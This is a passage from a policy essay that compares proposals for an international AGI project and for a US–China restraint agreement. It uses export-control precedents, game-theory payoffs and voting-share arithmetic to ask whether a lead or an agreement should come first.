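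*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress from the research group Forethought, sets out a more detailed plan of the same kind. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay companies to develop AGI and would ban frontier training outside the project. China could join later as a non-founding member, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

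In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes separate institutions for safety standards, chip exports and AGI development. An international agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear plants. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that did not meet those standards. The United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would build AGI in a public-private partnership. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot and invest more if it went well. Belfield compares this partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies' access depended on what they paid. He considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the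 risk of espionage.

A fourth proposal does not include a joint project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every mental task, until developers could build it safely. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

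| Proposal | Restrains or pools | China's place |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Both, in one institution | Possible co-founder |
| Belfield | Both, in separate institutions | Outside the project, but able to earn access to chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Restrains only | Co-leader |
| Forethought | Both, in one institution | Invited as a non-founding member |

Other recent ideas are less complete. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone. It proposes a division to prepare for diplomacy with rivals and a team to develop ways to verify an agreement, so that the government could still stop the project. At a lunch with G7 leaders in June 2026, the heads of two leading AI developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called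 for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no binding commitments resulted.

### Whether a lead or an agreement should come first

Supporters of a democratic coalition think it must get well ahead of China before anyone can safely slow down. Anthropic hopes democracies can secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the two countries were evenly matched at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. A developer with a year's lead can take some time to test a dangerous system, but with only a month's lead it would risk losing first place by doing so.

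On this view, chip controls are the main way to keep the lead. In US Senate testimony on Anthropic's position, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in these controls.

People can want a lead in AI without wanting to develop it as fast as possible. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were among the industry leaders who agreed in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down. Amodei also argued that working with China would allow more time for safety. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), objected that China was unlikely to negotiate with people who called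 it a "grave danger".

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. A rival with nuclear weapons would therefore see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the rival could steal the research, it might not need to attack, but the lead would disappear. Racing would also leave less time to learn how to control the system. Even if control succeeded, a few people in the winning country would hold enough power to end its democracy.

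Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so inspections would not have to be very reliable. But the result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, as the table shows. The last two values are invented.

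| Value of being the only one to race | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 12 | No level is enough |

In the last row, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes this view to supporters of racing. The dispute is therefore largely about what winning would be worth. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of its AI will value winning much less than someone who expects democracies to control the AI and use it well.

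Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country can influence whether its rival races. If they are right, a government that assumes China will race may help cause it to do so. Belfield thinks an allied project would alarm China less than a purely American one, because the United States could hardly persuade all its partners to join a surprise attack in secret. He still expects that a rival that could not win would have to accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten escalating coercion.

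### Keeping restraint separate from the project

John Wolf refused to make China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group depend on its missile sales. An AI restraint agreement could work similarly if it let China accept limits on dangerous training without joining or endorsing the allied project.

Belfield's plan comes closest to this because the chip agreement and the partnership are separate institutions, but its later stages link them again. Under the chip agreement, a country that meets the safety standards may buy the best chips. Belfield also suggests, however, that manufacturers might eventually sell the newest chips only to the partnership, which would later pass them on to organisations in participating countries. China could then comply with every rule while the best chips were reserved for a partnership it was not allowed to join.

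Hausenloy and colleagues and Forethought each propose a single plan in which other countries stop frontier training while the joint project continues. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, China and the United States accepted the same guidelines, though China later stretched them.

Joining a control regime without limiting one's own program is also harder for AI than for nuclear exports. A government can promise not to sell reactors to a third country without limiting its own weapons. A limit on dangerous training would cover the work the allied project existed to do, so China would want to know whether it bound the members too. Belfield proposes reassuring rivals with measures such as edited risk assessments and notice of large training runs. That might calm fears of a secret project, but it would not help a government that mainly feared falling behind a project it already knew about.

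### Publishing rules that outsiders can copy

China copied the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list almost exactly, years before it joined the group. An AGI consortium could similarly publish its thresholds for reporting a training run, its safety tests and its methods for tracking chips. Other governments could then adopt them without asking to join.

Some governments copied rules in this way without a club. Belfield noted in 2024 that American and European rules, and a draft Chinese law, all based extra scrutiny of AI models on the computing power used to train them. But the American government revoked its order in January 2025, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts. Foreign governments have less reason to keep a rule once the country that promoted it has dropped it.

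AI rules would also go out of date faster than a list of reactor parts. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models more capable even if developers use no more computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the computing thresholds, and outsiders would have to keep copying the changes. If the consortium updated its rules by consensus, any member could hold up a revision.

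Publication also has risks. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a technique for getting the same abilities from a smaller, safer model could make the largest models more powerful if everyone had it. A consortium could publish its tests and thresholds but might have to keep some safety research secret, even though outsiders would benefit most from that research.

The larger problem is enforcement. China's missile regulations closely matched the missile regime's list, yet Chinese companies went on selling parts to Iran. Customs officers can at least check a listed part at the border. A government that copied a training limit would have to check what its own companies were doing inside their data centres, and other countries would have to find out whether it was doing those checks.

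### Stating the price of entry and offering something for it

The United States got better results in the nuclear talks of the 1990s, when it named specific steps and a reward, than in the later missile talks, when it did not. A consortium that wanted China to accept limits should therefore state its conditions and control the reward for meeting them.

Forethought proposes the most specific terms. A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it had verifiably not trained a model using more than 10^27 operations without permission and had not attacked members' computer systems. It would receive a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Full members would also get votes and the right to buy the best chips.

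Forethought's draft treaty also reverses the consensus rule on admission. Under the draft, it would take a two-thirds majority to exclude a country willing to invest and follow the rules. China would therefore have a better chance of admission than it had with the missile regime.

Membership conditions are useful only if an applicant can meet them. Belfield would limit the partnership to liberal democracies allied with the United States, so China could not qualify by improving its laboratories or export controls. By contrast, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), membership in the body that China launched in Shanghai depends on being a sovereign state rather than on shared values. Belfield's chip agreement is more open than the partnership, since any country could qualify by meeting its standards.

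China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group took nine years, which seriously limits how far this lesson applies to an AGI project. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, so a negotiation of the same length would last through at least four generations, and the conditions might be obsolete before China met them.

The reward would also depend on promises that become harder to enforce as the project succeeds. If AGI gave its owners a decisive advantage, outsiders could do little to make them share profits or respect anyone's sovereignty. The government that gave China nuclear trade still needed Chinese cooperation on other matters, but the owners of AGI might need much less from China.

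### Settling the voting rule before a rival joins

The consortium proposals do not rely on consensus, so they avoid giving a rival the kind of veto that Russia has in Wassenaar. Belfield expects the US government to consult its partners and then decide for itself. The partners' main protection would be their ability to leave with their money, chips or talent.

Forethought would give the United States 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. It would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and offer the remaining 23% to new members and companies, though companies would have no vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains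 that giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions should make the project more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

Under these rules China could not block any decision by itself. Even if it bought the whole 23% on offer, it would hold about a quarter of the votes, and blocking a major decision takes more than a third. It would also have no say in the separate count of founders. But China and the founders other than the United States would together have close to 40% of the votes, enough to block a major decision the United States wanted. American officials might therefore want to limit China's stake, even if the draft allows a larger one.

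Intelsat used a similar rule. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. The most important decisions required another 12.5%, so the United States needed some European support. To get this arrangement quickly, it promised to renegotiate later. Under the final agreements, which took effect in 1973, its share could not exceed 40%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

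Intelsat shows that allies will accept an unequal rule, but not that a rival will. Its founders were committed to a system open to all states, yet the Soviet Union set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik is a clearer case of a rival club than anything China has founded in response to the export control clubs. It stayed small, which is some evidence that an early lead discourages competitors. But communications satellites did not threaten the Soviet Union's survival, so it had less reason to do everything it could to catch up.

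A rule that protects the founders also makes a seat less attractive. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the consensus rule gave China as much power as any other member. A quarter of the votes in a project that the United States usually controlled would be worth less. The promise to renegotiate might not make up for this, because Forethought would let the final arrangements wait until five years after the project built AGI.

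### Why nuclear restraint was easier for China to accept

China already had nuclear weapons when it agreed to restrict nuclear exports. The NPT recognised its right to keep them, and the suppliers' rules helped stop other countries from getting their own. China gave up some sales, but the restrictions protected its existing advantage.

An AGI consortium would instead require China to stop before reaching AGI while the United States and its allies went on. India's position in the nuclear system is a better comparison than China's, because India accepted limits on its nuclear exports but refused to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, which would have made it permanently inferior to the nuclear powers.

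China accepted a limit on its own weapons when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it signed only after its last test, and the treaty applied to the other nuclear powers as well. This suggests that China is more likely to join an AGI project that sets equal limits on all members than one that gives it a lower rank.

Scher and colleagues propose equal limits, since both countries would stop. Under their plan, the United States would make the larger sacrifice by giving up its technological lead. They acknowledge this, and also that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

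Events in 2026 fit the precedents. Fears of a catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi (Atlantic Council, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). Despite progress at the summit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety by early October (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

The export control clubs also never had to verify restraint of this kind. Katzke and Futerman think such verification would be feasible, because inspections work best when a dangerous project looks different from civilian activity and the economy does not depend on it. They expect a superintelligence project to fit this description, with huge data centres that satellites can see. This is doubtful, since companies already use such data centres to train the general-purpose models they sell. An inspector could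 see that a training run was large without knowing whether it was leading to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or greatly reduce the computing power it needs.

### Few chip suppliers, many model suppliers

The supply of advanced AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear dual-use items. Belfield, citing earlier research, reports that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies, which are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

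A refusal is much easier to maintain when there are few suppliers. If each supplier independently has a 95% chance of refusing a buyer, the chance that all of them refuse is 86% with three suppliers, 74% with six, and 5% with 59. The real difference is smaller, because companies in the same country follow the same export law. But the example shows why the nuclear suppliers needed so many members, while a chip agreement could start with five or six governments.

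Wolf's main argument for admitting China was that a significant supplier should follow the same rules as the others. That argument is weaker for the most advanced chips, because China mainly buys them, so the allies can restrict them without its help. They could offer it chips in return for accepting safety standards, as Belfield suggests, but they would not need its vote.

Concentration also makes refusal more provocative. A nuclear buyer that one company turned away could often try another, but a buyer refused by the only manufacturer may have to build its own industry. Belfield expects controls to encourage smuggling, domestic chipmaking and research into training with fewer chips. He wrote in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. If it comes sooner, the allies will lose both their means of restraining China and the best reward they can offer it.

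In AI models, unlike in chips, China is one of the main suppliers, and many of its companies publish their models for anyone to download. An agreement to limit dangerous models would have a large gap if China stayed out, so Wolf's argument applies to models but not to chips. China's draft catalogue of restricted AI technologies would not close this gap, because it exempts technology that is already public.

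China's role as a supplier also reduces the value of what a consortium could offer. Forethought proposes rewarding countries in good standing with access to the project's models. Chinese companies might want this, because some American models are unavailable to them. According to Chhabra, Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But governments that can use Chinese models freely would give up little by staying outside, unless the project's models were much better.

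The lessons of the export control clubs may therefore apply differently to chips and models. The allies could keep control of chip exports among themselves and offer to supply chips on published conditions. To limit the most dangerous models, they would need China's agreement from the start, probably on equal terms.

### What would favour each forecast

If China began racing to build AGI after the allies announced a project, Katzke and Futerman could say that the project provoked it, and supporters of a democratic lead could say that China would have raced anyway. As with China's space station, dated plans and budgets would be better evidence of who was right than the order of the announcements.

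| Observation | Forecast it would favour |
|---|---|
| China starts a large AGI programme that it had not planned or funded before the allied project | Racing defeats itself |
| Sabotage or threats against data centres increase as the allies' lead grows | Racing defeats itself |
| China accepts inspections of its data centres in return for equal limits, while the two sides are close | Racing defeats itself, because an agreement did not need a lead |
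| China refuses equal limits with workable inspections, then accepts similar terms after falling further behind | A lead must come first |
| The allies use a growing lead to delay systems that they consider unsafe | A lead must come first |
| The allies keep going at full speed however far ahead they are | Neither the lead nor the race has bought safety |

The case for a lead depends on the leader slowing down at the right time. Researchers can check whether it does from release dates and delayed training runs, without knowing China's intentions. China's reaction is harder to predict. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would respond if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

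The United States could best test China's willingness to hold back by proposing equal limits on both countries, with inspections on both sides. A Chinese refusal would be strong evidence for building a lead first. Trump's decision in October shows what the American government was unwilling to do, but not how China would have answered.
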